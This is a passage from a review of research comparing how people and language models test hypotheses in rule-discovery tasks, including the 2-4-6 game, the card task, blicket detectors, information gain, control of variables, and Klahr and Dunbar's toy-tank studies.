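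Those counts probably exaggerate how much the spelling theories matter. Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for words such as "letter" and "syllable" and counted a game if at least one hypothesis contained such a word. GPT-5.2-Chat solved its successful games in 5.6 turns on average, so a failed game gave it far more chances to mention spelling. The drift toward spelling may also result from failure, since a player who has tried every sensible category has little left to test except the words themselves. Among the weakest models, spelling theories were not significantly more common in failed games than in solved ones.

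### Remedies borrowed from human studies

If positive testing causes some of these failures, getting a model to test differently should help it find more rules. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, both borrowed from research on people.

One rule-discovery task for language models is based on the DAX and MED experiment by Tweney and colleagues, whose participants did much better when they looked for two rules instead of one. DAX is the hidden rule, and MED covers everything that doesn't fit it. The model must give a rule for each, and after each test it receives "DAX" or "MED" as feedback instead of "yes" or "no".

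The other remedy, "think in opposites", comes from a study by Erika Branchini and colleagues, who found that training people in it helped them to falsify their hypotheses. The instructions tell the model to pick one feature of the example, think of a triple that is opposite in that respect and test whether it still fits the rule. For 2-4-6, whose numbers are all even, the model might try 3-5-7. If that fits too, evenness probably doesn't matter.

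The paper's main result is that these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. That result averages the two remedies and covers only the six set-ups with reasoning. Over all 11 set-ups, success rose from 32% to 39%.

| Set-ups | No remedy | Think in opposites | DAX and MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Each remedy improved the results of all six set-ups with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the least room to improve and went from 73% to 78% with both. Without reasoning, thinking in opposites gave a small average gain, though Qwen3-8B stayed at 6%. Looking for two rules made three of the five models worse. Qwen3-32B fell from 33% to 10%, and much of that drop came before it had run a test. Its opening announcement was normally right in 18 games, but in only 8 when it had to announce two rules, and in the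 two-rule version it found no more rules after the opening announcement. Having to describe MED as well may be too much for a model that can't think before it writes.

Running more negative tests may explain some of the remedies' gains, but not all of them. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B went from 0.14 negative tests per positive one to 0.54 when thinking in opposites, and its success rate rose from 41% to 61%. But QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, improved from 50% to 59% with almost no change in its ratio, and GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, improved from 11% to 16% while running fewer negative tests than before.

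The DAX and MED results are also hard to compare with the human ones. For models that reason, the ratio of negative to positive tests rose, whereas Tweney and colleagues' participants ran fewer negative tests. Part of the difference may come from how tests are counted. Since MED means "not DAX", a triple that a model picks as an example of MED counts as a negative test of its DAX rule, even if the model picked it to confirm its MED rule.

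The remedies may also help models think of rules they would otherwise miss, since their effects varied with the kind of rule. On rules about positive and negative numbers, the six set-ups with reasoning normally succeeded 14% of the time. Looking for two rules raised this to 72%, while thinking in opposites raised it only to 26%. On rules about properties such as being prime or ending in 1, looking for two rules lowered success from 65% to 57%. A general improvement in testing should have helped more evenly. Perhaps a model that has to describe the numbers that don't fit is more likely to notice that they have a different sign.

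The instructions may also have made rules about the sign of the numbers unusually hard to find. They say the hidden rule isn't like "all numbers above 50", and a careful reader could take that to exclude "all positive".

### Training a model to test differently

Jhaveri and colleagues tried to train models to think in opposites without being told to. They first recorded the tests that models chose, and the reasoning behind them, when the instructions did tell them to think in opposites. Then they trained models to produce the same tests and reasoning from the ordinary instructions. The training set had 72,000 such turns, including turns from games in which the model never found the rule.

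After training on its own record, Qwen3-32B found 64% of the rules without any reminder, up from 41%. This was slightly better than the 61% it had reached with the instructions. Qwen3-8B improved from 21% to 35% after training on its own record, though the gain was not quite statistically significant. It reached 59% when trained on the larger model's record instead.

The test used rules that were not in the training games, so the models had not simply memorised answers. But many of the test rules were similar to training rules. Training included "all even", "ascending" and "all end with 6", while the test included "all odd", "descending" and "all end with 1". The models may have learned how to test a rule and also what sort of rule to expect, which the recorded reasoning could easily have taught them.

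Performance on other tasks is better evidence of a general change. The researchers used a causal puzzle in which the player places objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on. After training only on number games, Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these puzzles, up from 57%. Without training, it solved 86% when given a version of the opposites instructions written for the puzzle. Qwen3-8B improved only from 32% to 34% after training on its own record.

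They also gave the models hard mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong and let them try again up to five times. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved with training. It eventually solved 60% of AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, up from 33%, and 40% of a harder set, up from 30%. Qwen3-32B went from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on the harder set, but neither difference is reliable.

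The larger model, Qwen3-32B, improved at the puzzle, and the smaller one, Qwen3-8B, improved at mathematics. Qwen3-32B may not have clearly improved at mathematics because it was already good at it, and Qwen3-8B may be too weak for what it learned to help with the puzzle. Still, a clear gain on both tasks by either model would have been stronger evidence that training had instilled a general habit of questioning its own ideas. The mathematics task is also only loosely related to choosing tests, because the model is told that its answer is wrong without having looked for evidence against it, like a student in Wason's experiment whose announced rule he had just rejected.

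### The card task and word matching

In all of these games, the model comes up with its own hypothesis before testing it. Wason's card task removes that step by stating the rule and asking only which cards could show that it is false. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) used this task in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* to test whether models' mistakes come from a preference for confirming evidence.

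In one example, the rule is that every card with an odd number on one side has an uppercase letter on the other, and the cards include 7, D and d. The correct choice to test the rule is 7 and d, but people typically choose 7 and D. Those two cards could confirm the rule, but they are also the ones the rule mentions, so people might be picking them by matching words, without much thought about evidence.

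Adding "not" to the rule makes the two explanations, confirmation and matching, predict different choices. If the rule says that the opposite side is not an uppercase letter, someone looking for confirmation should choose 7 and d. Someone matching the words in the rule should still choose 7 and D, which is now correct. People tend to choose 7 and D, which is why many psychologists attribute the mistake people make without "not" to matching.

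Abe and colleagues wrote 160 problems with "not" in various places and gave them to nine open-weight models. Half the problems used arbitrary rules like the one about letters, and half used norms, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". In the basic version, without worked examples, the four reasoning models answered 40% to 70% of the arbitrary problems correctly. Like people, all nine models did better with norms, and three of the reasoning models scored between 97.5% and 100% on the norm problems.

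The mistakes on norms look more like matching. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't use reasoning, always chose the card that could reveal a broken norm when the norm mentioned what was on the card, but only 47.5% of the time otherwise. It didn't generally favor cards that could confirm the norm, either. It chose the confirming card in 62.5% of problems where the norm mentioned what was on it and in none of the others.

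Matching explains less about the stronger models. Three of the four reasoning models made almost no mistakes on norms, which leaves few errors to explain. On arbitrary rules, they were more likely to choose a wrong card if the rule did not mention it, the opposite of what matching predicts. Qwen3-32B, for example, wrongly chose the confirming card in 17.5% of problems when the rule mentioned it and 32.5% when it didn't.

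Even so, the result raises the question of why models choose the tests they do in the number games. A model that proposes "three even numbers" and then tests 8-10-12 may do so to confirm its rule, or only because those numbers match the words it has written. The usual ratio of negative to positive tests can't distinguish these explanations. A game in which the model's own hypothesis contained a "not" might, because confirming and matching would then suggest different triples. The explanation affects which remedy to choose, because telling a model to doubt its hypothesis is of limited use if the model is only matching words.

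### Models released since mid-2026

The models in these experiments are all older than the leading systems of late 2026. The closest results for a newer model come from a set of 70 discovery games released in August in *DiG-bench* (Griffiths, Kurth-Nelson and Whittington, 2026). The games show the player short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, and the player has to work out both the rules and how to win. In P-3, the game close to Wason's task, the player asks whether strings of its choice satisfy a hidden rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. For every game, at least one person found the solution on the first attempt, which shows that the games are solvable but is little evidence of how an average person would do.

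The strongest model in the original tests won 71.4% of the games overall, but only 40% of those in the two hardest of the seven tiers. A month later, *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. With a basic scaffold, the model won 11 games at medium reasoning effort, 16 at high effort and 19 at maximum effort. With the paper's own scaffold, also called Schema, it won 19, 20 and 21 games at the same three levels.

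With the basic scaffold, as in the Qwen3 comparison, more reasoning led to more discoveries. The published scores count games won and lives lost, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra also ran a larger share of negative tests. Winning is also not the same as announcing a correct rule. In P-3, for example, a player with a slightly wrong rule could pass the quiz if none of the new strings exposed the error.

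Schema lets the model choose its tests but changes how the model handles the results. The model writes its current hypothesis as a program that predicts what each action will do. The scaffold checks this program against everything that has happened so far and reports each wrong prediction, so the model doesn't have to remember earlier results that contradict its hypothesis. The scaffold also stops a planned series of actions as soon as one has an unexpected outcome. At medium effort, this reduced lives lost across the 21 games from 96 to 34.

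Zeng and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of the scaffold on a different set of games, ARC-AGI-3, where the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar grid puzzles. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games, using a score that rewards finishing levels in few actions. The full scaffold scored 72.9%. The score was 62.3% without the check against past results, and 58.8% when the model kept its hypothesis in prose instead of a program. It was lowest, at 52.4%, when the model could continue a plan after a prediction had failed. In one level, the model assumed it could use refuelling stations more than once. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign of a problem, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

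## Choosing experiments that tell hypotheses apart

The measures of biased testing compare each test with a single hypothesis. An investigator often has several in mind, and a good test then gives a result that depends on which of them is true. Psychologists study this choice with the blicket detector, a toy machine that Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. The machine lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. The player can't recognise a blicket by looking and has to try objects on the machine. Under an "any" (disjunctive) rule, one blicket is enough to turn on the light, while under an "all" (conjunctive) rule, every blicket must be on the machine at once. The causal puzzle that Jhaveri and colleagues used to check their trained models is a version of this game.

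### How much a test can tell

Suppose a player has four objects, A, B, C and D, and knows that exactly two are blickets. The six possible pairs and two possible rules make 12 hypotheses. If all 12 are equally likely, the value of the first test depends only on how many objects the player puts on the machine.

| On the machine | "Any" hypotheses predicting light | "All" hypotheses predicting light | Total, of 12 | Expected information gain |
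|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.81 bits |
| A, B | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 bit |
| A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0.81 bits |
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 bits |

Information gain is the amount by which a result reduces uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. When the hypotheses are equally likely and each makes a definite prediction, a result that cuts their number from *N* to *n* gains log₂(*N*/*n*) bits, so halving the number gains one bit. Of the 12 hypotheses, 3 predict that A alone will light the machine. If it does, those 3 remain and the gain is 2 bits. If it doesn't, the other 9 remain and the gain is 0.42 bits. The average gain is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42, or 0.81 bits. Putting all four objects on the machine gains no information because every hypothesis predicts light.

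The general formula also covers hypotheses that are not equally likely:

expected gain of test *x* = *U* − Σ P(*y* | *x*) × *U*(*y*)

Here *U* is the uncertainty before the test, *y* is a possible result, and *U*(*y*) is the uncertainty that would remain after *y*. Uncertainty means entropy, −Σ P(*h*) log₂ P(*h*), summed over the hypotheses *h*. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits the measure to a 1956 paper by Lindley.

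Three yes-or-no tests can produce only eight patterns of results, so guaranteeing the right answer among 12 hypotheses takes at least four tests. Four are enough for a player who chooses well. Suppose the blickets are B and D and the rule is "all". The player tries A and B, and the machine stays dark, which leaves six hypotheses. The player then tries A, B and C together, and it stays dark again, which rules out the last "any" hypothesis and shows that D is a blicket, with three possible partners. A and D don't light the machine, but B and D do, so the partner is B.

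### People and models at the machine

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a machine with four objects, two of which were blickets. A third chose their own tests. Another third each watched one of these choosers' tests and results. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of a chooser's tests instead of their own. Everyone then had to identify the blickets and say whether the rule was "any" or "all".

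On "all" machines, 69% of the choosers identified the blickets, compared with 45% of the watchers and 12% of the proposers. For identifying the rule, which guessing would get right half the time, the figures were 82%, 69% and 57%.

The choosers and watchers had the same evidence, so the information gain of their tests was identical. Information gain measures how much someone could learn by using all the evidence, and the watchers used less of it. Samiei and colleagues think choosers benefit because they test the hypotheses they are considering at that moment. The researchers conclude from the proposers' results that planning tests does not help people who can't see the outcomes of those tests. A simpler explanation for why the proposers did worst may be that some took the outcomes they saw as the results of their own tests, and so reasoned from false data.

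Six language models also chose their own tests on 24 machines of each kind. A machine counts as solved if the player correctly identifies both the blickets and the rule.

| Player | "Any" machines solved | "All" machines solved | Average tests in solved "all" games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing tests | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
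| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 solved a larger share of the "all" machines than the ordinary adults did (92% against 67%) and used slightly fewer tests when it succeeded. The paper emphasises that even strong models fall short of the "top human" group, who solved every "all" machine in 8.5 tests on average. But the researchers picked the six people per rule in that group because they got everything right, and GPT-5 would also have a perfect record if only its successful games were counted.

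Using few tests is not always a sign of skill. Adults averaged 9.6 tests on "all" machines overall and 11.2 when they succeeded, so those who failed stopped after about six on average. Many probably needed more evidence rather than better-chosen tests.

A simple plan never needs more than eight tests. The player first puts each object on the machine alone. Under an "any" rule, each blicket lights the machine, so the player has the answer. If no object lights it, the player tests all the objects but one, leaving out a different object each time. Under an "all" rule, the machine lights unless the missing object is a blicket. On average, successful adults and four of the six models used more than eight tests on "all" machines. The other two, DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini, used eight or fewer but failed most of the time.

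The plan also casts doubt on whether "all" rules are inherently harder to discover. Samiei and colleagues attribute the extra tests to the greater ambiguity of "all" machines, but the two rules are mirror images. Testing single objects reveals the blickets under an "any" rule and can't reveal them under an "all" rule, while leaving out one object at a time does the reverse. Either test is worth 0.81 bits as the first move in the 12-hypothesis game. The adults in this experiment typically began with single objects and only gradually moved to pairs, which gave them an early advantage on "any" machines.

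### A preference for "any" rules

Models may also do worse on "all" machines because they expect "any" rules. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o usually recognised "any" rules but had trouble with "all" rules, even when the evidence for an "all" rule was as good or better.

To separate this expectation from poor choice of tests, the researchers gave models a written version of an experiment in which the participant only watches. In the final round, the machine stays dark with object A alone and with B alone, but lights up with A and C together. Nobody tries C alone. If the rule is "all", A and C are both blickets, but if it is "any", only C is. The answer about A shows which rule the participant has assumed. Earlier rounds, with other objects on the same machine, give evidence for one rule or the other,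 or leave the rule unclear. In the human studies, preschool children readily accepted an "all" rule when the earlier evidence supported it, while adults tended to stick with "any". The models' answers resembled the adults'.

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this preference from human writing. They also found that models explored less on "any" machines and took this as another sign of bias. That evidence is weaker, because a player who starts by testing single objects will finish sooner on an "any" machine, whatever rule they expect.

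The researchers reduced the bias by having the model list many different hypotheses and treat them all as equally likely. They then instructed it to choose actions that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, update the list after each result, and repeat. In games with eight objects, models that started with a longer list explored better and answered more questions correctly, and the gap between the two rules disappeared.

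The equal weights may have helped by leading the model to take "all" hypotheses as seriously as the others. But the list also gives the model a written record to check each result against, and a scaffold called Schema improved scores in other discovery games by enforcing such checks. The experiment doesn't show which mattered more. GPT-5's 22 out of 24 suggests that a stronger model may need neither the weights nor the record, although o4-mini, also a reasoning model, solved 18 "any" machines and only 6 "all" machines.

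### Changing one thing at a time

The eight-test plan works because it compares cases that differ in only one object. Developmental psychologists call this the control-of-variables strategy. The experimenter changes one factor, holds everything else fixed, and attributes any difference in the result to that factor. Someone who moves a plant to a sunnier window and also waters it more can't tell which change helped. Children do not reliably discover the strategy for themselves. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) summarises a 1999 study by Zhe Chen and David Klahr in which children aged eight to ten needed training before they learned the strategy and applied it to new problems.

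Changing one thing at a time can also fail. Under an "all" rule, adding single objects to an empty machine never turns on the light. *Nothing's plenty* (2018), a paper on physics education, argues more generally that controlling variables is poorly suited to finding relations that appear only when several quantities change at once. It describes an alternative in which students collect cases with the same outcome and look for what those cases have in common.

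Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, tested whether seven older models, including GPT-4o, control variables when they experiment. In each task, the model sets the values of three to five variables, sees the resulting number, and has to find the formula that produces it, such as A + B/C. Without being told to change one variable at a time, the models changed exactly one in only 22% of the exploratory steps that the researchers labelled. With that instruction, the share rose to 92%.

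Success improved much less. Without worked examples, Llama 3.3 70B went from finding 13% of the formulas to 25%, and GPT-4o from 16% to 20%. Even these gains can't all come from better experiments, because the guided version also told the model whether its formula was right. In another variant, the researchers supplied observations that changed one variable at a time, and the best model still found only 17% of the formulas. These models were bad at both controlling variables and working out a formula from well-controlled data.

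For some newer models, designing the experiment seems to be the bigger problem. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can identify which of several randomly named variables directly affect an outcome. The agent can buy passive observations or, at a higher price, experiments in which it sets variables to chosen values. Indirect effects make the task difficult. If X raises M and M raises the outcome, then raising X also raises the outcome, even though X has no direct effect on it. The agent can discover this only by holding M fixed while it changes X, because otherwise X will change M too.

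Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right direct causes in 14 of 15 tasks when Liu and colleagues gave it results from controlled experiments, which held the other variables fixed, but in only 9 of 15 when the other variables could vary. But the model ran no controlled experiments itself in 15 further tasks, where the researchers showed it the full causal diagram and asked only for the size of each effect.

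Of six other models that attempted the same 15 tasks, two ran about ten controlled experiments per task and four ran at most one. When their instructions included a written five-step procedure, three models that had run no controlled experiments ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per task, and they solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra controlled variables without being prompted to and solved all 15 tasks.

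Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the ability. Their results make this less clear, because two other models also controlled variables without being told to, yet solved only 60% and 53% of the tasks, fewer than two of the three models that needed instructions. Controlling variables is evidently only part of what GPT-6 Astra does well.

The paper also attributes 94.5% of models' errors to the experiments they ran or failed to run, and almost none to misreading results. The scoring method inflates that figure. It counts a variable as untested if the model drew its conclusion about it from passive observations, and a model that never tests a variable has no result to misread. The comparison between 14 and 9 solved tasks is better evidence, since only the data given to the model differed.

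### Working out what each hypothesis predicts

A player can't calculate the information gain of a test without knowing what each hypothesis predicts. Working out these predictions is quick in the blicket game, but in a complicated system it can be the hardest step.

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built simulated organisms with 20 invented genes that influence one another. In each diseased organism, one gene is stuck at high or low activity, or an external signal is permanently on. An AI agent must identify the fault by raising, lowering or blocking genes, switching on signals, and observing the effect on three visible traits. Because the researchers know the whole network, they can simulate every possible experiment under every possible fault. They call an experiment discriminating if its result would differ between the true fault and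 another fault that fits the initial symptoms.

Seven models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families chose discriminating experiments 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choice. The difference is consistent across organisms but small. It probably understates how purposeful the models were, since they didn't know the network at first and needed some experiments to learn how the genes were connected.

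In 91% of the sessions where experiments could separate the true fault from a rival, the agent ran at least one discriminating experiment before giving its diagnosis. The diagnosis was correct in only 30% of those sessions, even though the agent typically ran another 16 experiments after the first discriminating one.

All seven models then received the same records of past sessions, cut off just before the diagnosis. When a record came with two candidate faults and the result each predicted for every experiment, the models picked the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, they were right 51% to 74% of the time. They could find and understand the decisive result in a long record, but often couldn't work out what results each fault predicted. A model with this weakness would also struggle to choose experiments that tell hypotheses apart, because it wouldn't know where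 their predictions differed.

Agents that pushed the faulty component both up and down diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that pushed it in only one direction. Opposite changes to the same component may make its role easier to see. But Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge that the successful agents may have tested the component more thoroughly because they already suspected it.

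### What information gain leaves out

To calculate information gain, a researcher must fix a list of hypotheses in advance, but the player may be considering different ones. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, let 85 children aged four and five play with a three-object blicket machine for as long as they liked. The researchers compared the children with ideal learners that chose tests to narrow down a list of 11 "any" and "all" hypotheses.

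By that standard, the children wasted many tests. About two-thirds of them tried the same objects in a different order, some repeated tests they had already run, and nearly a fifth checked whether the machine would light up with nothing on it. None of these tests can eliminate a hypothesis on the researchers' list. But a real machine might respond to the order of the objects or work only some of the time. Kosoy and colleagues think the children were testing possibilities like these, which were not among the ideal learners' hypotheses.

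A demonstration of both kinds of machine helped the children focus. Of those who saw it, 71% produced enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of those who saw only ambiguous examples. But the children who saw the demonstration were just as likely to vary the order, even though it gave them little reason to, so some of this testing may be habit or play.

A language model that stops to check whether its equipment is reliable would lose marks in the same way. A model also gets no credit on this measure for thinking of a new hypothesis.

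The simple version of the measure counts the hypotheses that each result eliminates, so noise is a problem for it. The general formula can handle noise if the investigator knows how often errors occur. In the 12-hypothesis game, testing two objects first is worth 1 bit if the machine is perfectly reliable, and repeating the test adds nothing. If the machine errs one time in ten, the same test is worth only 0.53 bits, and repeating it adds another 0.21. A child who repeats a test may therefore be acting sensibly if the machine is unreliable.

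The formula doesn't account for the time or money an experiment takes, so a year-long experiment ranks above a one-minute experiment if it is expected to yield slightly more information. In Causal Discovery Bench, every observation and experiment costs money and the results are noisy, so an agent has to decide how much data to buy for each question. Liu and colleagues calculate that a reliable experiment typically needs about seven samples. When they limited how much the agent could buy at once, the share of tasks it solved rose from 21% to 64%, with the best results at a limit of seven. The share of tasks in which it ran controlled experiments also rose, from 22% to 73%. Without the limit, the agent needed a budget 125 times larger to raise the share of tasks solved from 17% to 78%, and it still ran almost no controlled experiments.

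Even when tests are free and the list of hypotheses is right, the most informative next test isn't always the best one. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that a test with little immediate value may be needed to set up a much better one. One of Kosoy and colleagues' ideal learners always chose the test with the highest immediate gain, and the other planned the whole sequence. When both started from the six hypotheses with exactly two blickets, the first learner needed 4 tests on average and the planner needed 3.5. Planning the whole sequence is easy with three objects but quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible tests grows.

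In realistic scientific problems, researchers may be unable to calculate even the immediate gain exactly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests how well agents plan experiments to identify the mechanism of a chemical reaction. An exact calculation would average over every plausible set of reaction rates for each mechanism and every result the experiment might give. The paper instead holds the rates fixed and calculates an approximate gain, which it describes as an optimistic reference. An agent that departs from this reference may be choosing badly, or it may be allowing for uncertainty about the rates, which the reference ignores.

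## Searching among possible hypotheses

Information gain can only rank tests of hypotheses that someone has already thought of. Most investigators don't have a complete list of hypotheses, and the right one may be of a kind that hasn't occurred to them.

David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar's *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988) presents a theory largely about how people get to such an answer. It describes discovery as a search through two linked spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. People use a hypothesis to choose which test to run, and may change the hypothesis after seeing the result. Someone who has run out of hypotheses can also run tests just to see what happens, and find a new hypothesis in the results.

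### An unexplained key on a toy vehicle

*Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) describes the studies behind the theory. The studies used BigTrak, a six-wheeled toy tank with a keypad. The user types in up to 16 instructions, such as "forward 3" or "fire 2", and the tank carries them out. Twenty students at Carnegie Mellon University, all with some programming experience, learned every key but one in about 20 minutes. The experimenter then pointed to a key marked RPT, explained that it took a number, and asked them to find out how it worked.

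RPT 2 repeats the last two instructions once, RPT 3 repeats the last three once, and so on. None of the students guessed this at the start. Seventeen of the 20 assumed that the number was how many times to repeat something, just as "fire 2" fires twice.

Dunbar and Klahr call an assumption like this a frame, meaning an outline with slots to fill in. One slot is the number's role. Others are what the tank repeats (one step, the whole program or part of it) and how many times. As long as students treat the number as a count, changing the other slots won't lead them to the right rule. They first have to see that the number selects which instructions to repeat.

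The table shows what four hypotheses predict the tank will do again after the program "forward 1, fire 1, turn right 15".

| Hypothesis about RPT *N* | RPT 1 | RPT 2 | RPT 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program, *N* times | whole program once | whole program twice | whole program three times |
| Last step, *N* times | turn once | turn twice | turn three times |
| Whole program once, whatever *N* is | whole program once | whole program once | whole program once |
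| Last *N* steps, once (correct) | turn once | fire and turn once | whole program once |

Only RPT 2 separates the correct rule from all the others. A one-step program with RPT 1 separates none of them.

Nineteen of the 20 students found the rule within 45 minutes, after an average of 19.8 minutes and 18.2 programs. Thirteen changed frame after running a program like the RPT 2 one above and noticing which steps the tank repeated. Dunbar and Klahr call these students experimenters. Once their counting hypotheses had failed, they ran an average of six tests without stating any hypothesis, varying the number or the length of the program. The other seven, the theorists, changed frame without needing such a result. They had seen the tank repeat the last step in some tests and the whole program in others, and they inferred that the number must control how much it repeats.

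Six tests run without a hypothesis led the experimenters to the answer. The usual measures of biased testing would miss these tests, because a test can only be positive or negative in relation to a hypothesis.

To check that people could reach the right rule by thought alone, Dunbar and Klahr asked ten other students to list ways the key might work before trying it. The experimenter then asked them what other participants might have proposed and what the tank's designers might have considered. Five of the ten named the correct rule. All ten then solved the problem, in an average of 6.2 minutes and 5.7 tests. The five who had not named the rule beforehand found it only after an informative test.

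The second group needed about a third as many tests as the first, which suggests that listing hypotheses is worth the effort. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 6.2 minutes exclude the time spent listing, and the extra prompts gave participants a hint that the obvious answer might be wrong. But the study shows that people's first guesses are a poor indication of which hypotheses they can think of.

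### Children who ran the same tests

Dunbar and Klahr also gave the task to 22 children aged 8 to 11, who had each taken 45 hours of programming lessons. Only two found the rule, although 14 said they were certain they had.

Poor tests explain little of this. The children ran 13 programs on average, somewhat fewer than the adults, and more of theirs were uninformative one-step programs. But 17% of their tests were of the most informative kind, the same share as for the adults. The adults used these results to change frame, while the 20 children who failed kept treating the number as a count. When RPT 2 repeated a program once instead of twice, some of these children decided that the key repeats the program *N* − 1 times, or *N*/2 times. Three saw the tank repeat the last two steps and concluded that it always repeats the last two steps *N* times. No adult proposed any of these rules.

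The children built the rule "*N*/2 times" to fit the result they were looking at, rather than choosing it from a list, and often didn't check it against earlier results. Neil Bramley and colleagues found in 2018 that adults also build hypotheses from particular examples. Their task was based on the game Zendo, in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of objects. They compared two models of how people come up with rules. One assembled rules from the features of an arrangement known to fit, and the other generated rules without looking at an example and then checked them. The first matched people's guesses better.

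Generating hypotheses this way is efficient, but it makes them depend on whichever examples come first. Wason's opening triple, 2-4-6, misled students for the same reason.

The toy tank task also leaves out some of the search. Students could not choose their equipment, and they needed no special notation for the tank's movements. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) adds two spaces to the theory, one of ways to represent data and one of types of experiment.

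### When the goal gets in the way

Students in the tank study only had to find out how a key worked. Dunbar later studied people who had a more specific result in mind. *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (Dunbar, 1989) is an early report of this work, which became a journal article in 1993. The task was based on a real discovery for which François Jacob and Jacques Monod shared a Nobel Prize in 1965. They found that some genes in the bacterium *E. coli* keep others switched off until they are needed.

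Twenty students at McGill University, who had taken one introductory biology course, learned to run simulated genetics experiments. In the training example, one gene switched others on when a nutrient was present. The students then saw a new set of genes that produced an enzyme only when the sugar lactose was present, and had to find out how three other genes, called I, O and P, controlled them. I and O work together to hold back enzyme production until lactose is present, and P does nothing.

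All 20 students began by assuming that at least one of the three genes switches production on. If so, removing that gene should stop production, and 18 of them spent their first three experiments removing each gene in turn, but production never stopped. The bacterium behaved normally without P, but without I or O it usually made far more enzyme than before, even with no lactose. This is a strong clue that the missing gene had been holding production back.

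The students responded in three ways. Six kept looking for a gene that switches production on and reinterpreted the evidence to fit. Others searched systematically through combinations of genes and lactose for the result they wanted. The rest set a new goal of explaining why the enzyme had increased. Only students in this last group discovered that the genes work by inhibition, and there were five of them.

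Those five ran no more experiments than the others and took no less time. The average was 16 experiments, only 3 of them without lactose. All 20 got the surprising result early on, but they differed in whether they treated it as a failure to find a switch or as something to explain.

In a second study, Dunbar changed the task so that students could find the gene they were looking for. They then turned to the odd results and discovered the inhibition as well. The goal of finding that gene seems to have kept students from considering other explanations, even though they were capable of thinking of them. An AI agent instructed to find evidence of a particular effect might get stuck in the same way.

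### Measuring the search in models

The simplest measure of how widely a model searches is the number of different hypotheses it proposes. Models often reword the same hypothesis, so researchers have to merge duplicates before counting. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system around GPT-4o that proposes and tests up to 500 hypotheses about a dataset. Separate GPT-4o calls then compare similar hypotheses and merge those the model judges equivalent. The researchers note that repeatedly asking a model for hypotheses does not reliably produce a diverse set.

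A diverse set of hypotheses can still be dull, so Agarwal and colleagues also measure surprise. They ask the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after it is given the test result. Suppose it answers yes 8 times out of 10 before and once out of 10 after. Their formula combines the answers and puts the model's belief at 75% before and 45% after. The result counts as a surprise because the belief crossed 50%. Across 21 datasets, a search that favoured surprising areas found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. Experts were also surprised by about two-thirds of those they reviewed.

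Researchers can also measure how far a model's new hypothesis is from its old one after a result contradicts the old one. Some measure this distance with embeddings, which turn each text or program into a list of numbers so that similar ones lie close together. This can mislead when a small change in wording makes a large change in the idea. "Repeat the last step *N* times" and "repeat the last *N* steps once" would probably lie close together, but getting from one to the other is what makes the toy-tank task difficult. If researchers know the structure of the problem, they can instead count how many slots change. A child who goes from "*N* times" to "*N* − 1 times" has changed one slot and kept the frame.

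The measure closest to Klahr and Dunbar's theory is whether a model ever proposes a new kind of hypothesis. A high score on this measure isn't always good, because the new kind of hypothesis may be worse than the old one. In the word games described earlier, models that had failed to find a category such as "animals" sometimes changed frame and started proposing rules about spelling, which took them further from the correct answer.

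### A rule that changes during the game

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent can expand its hypothesis space when the evidence requires it. Their blicket machine comes with five objects and at first lights up when two of them, say A and B, are on it together. After it has lit up three times, the rule changes without warning. In the easy version, C alone now lights it, and in the hard version, C, D and E must be on it together. The instructions mention "any" and "all" rules but never suggest that a rule might change.

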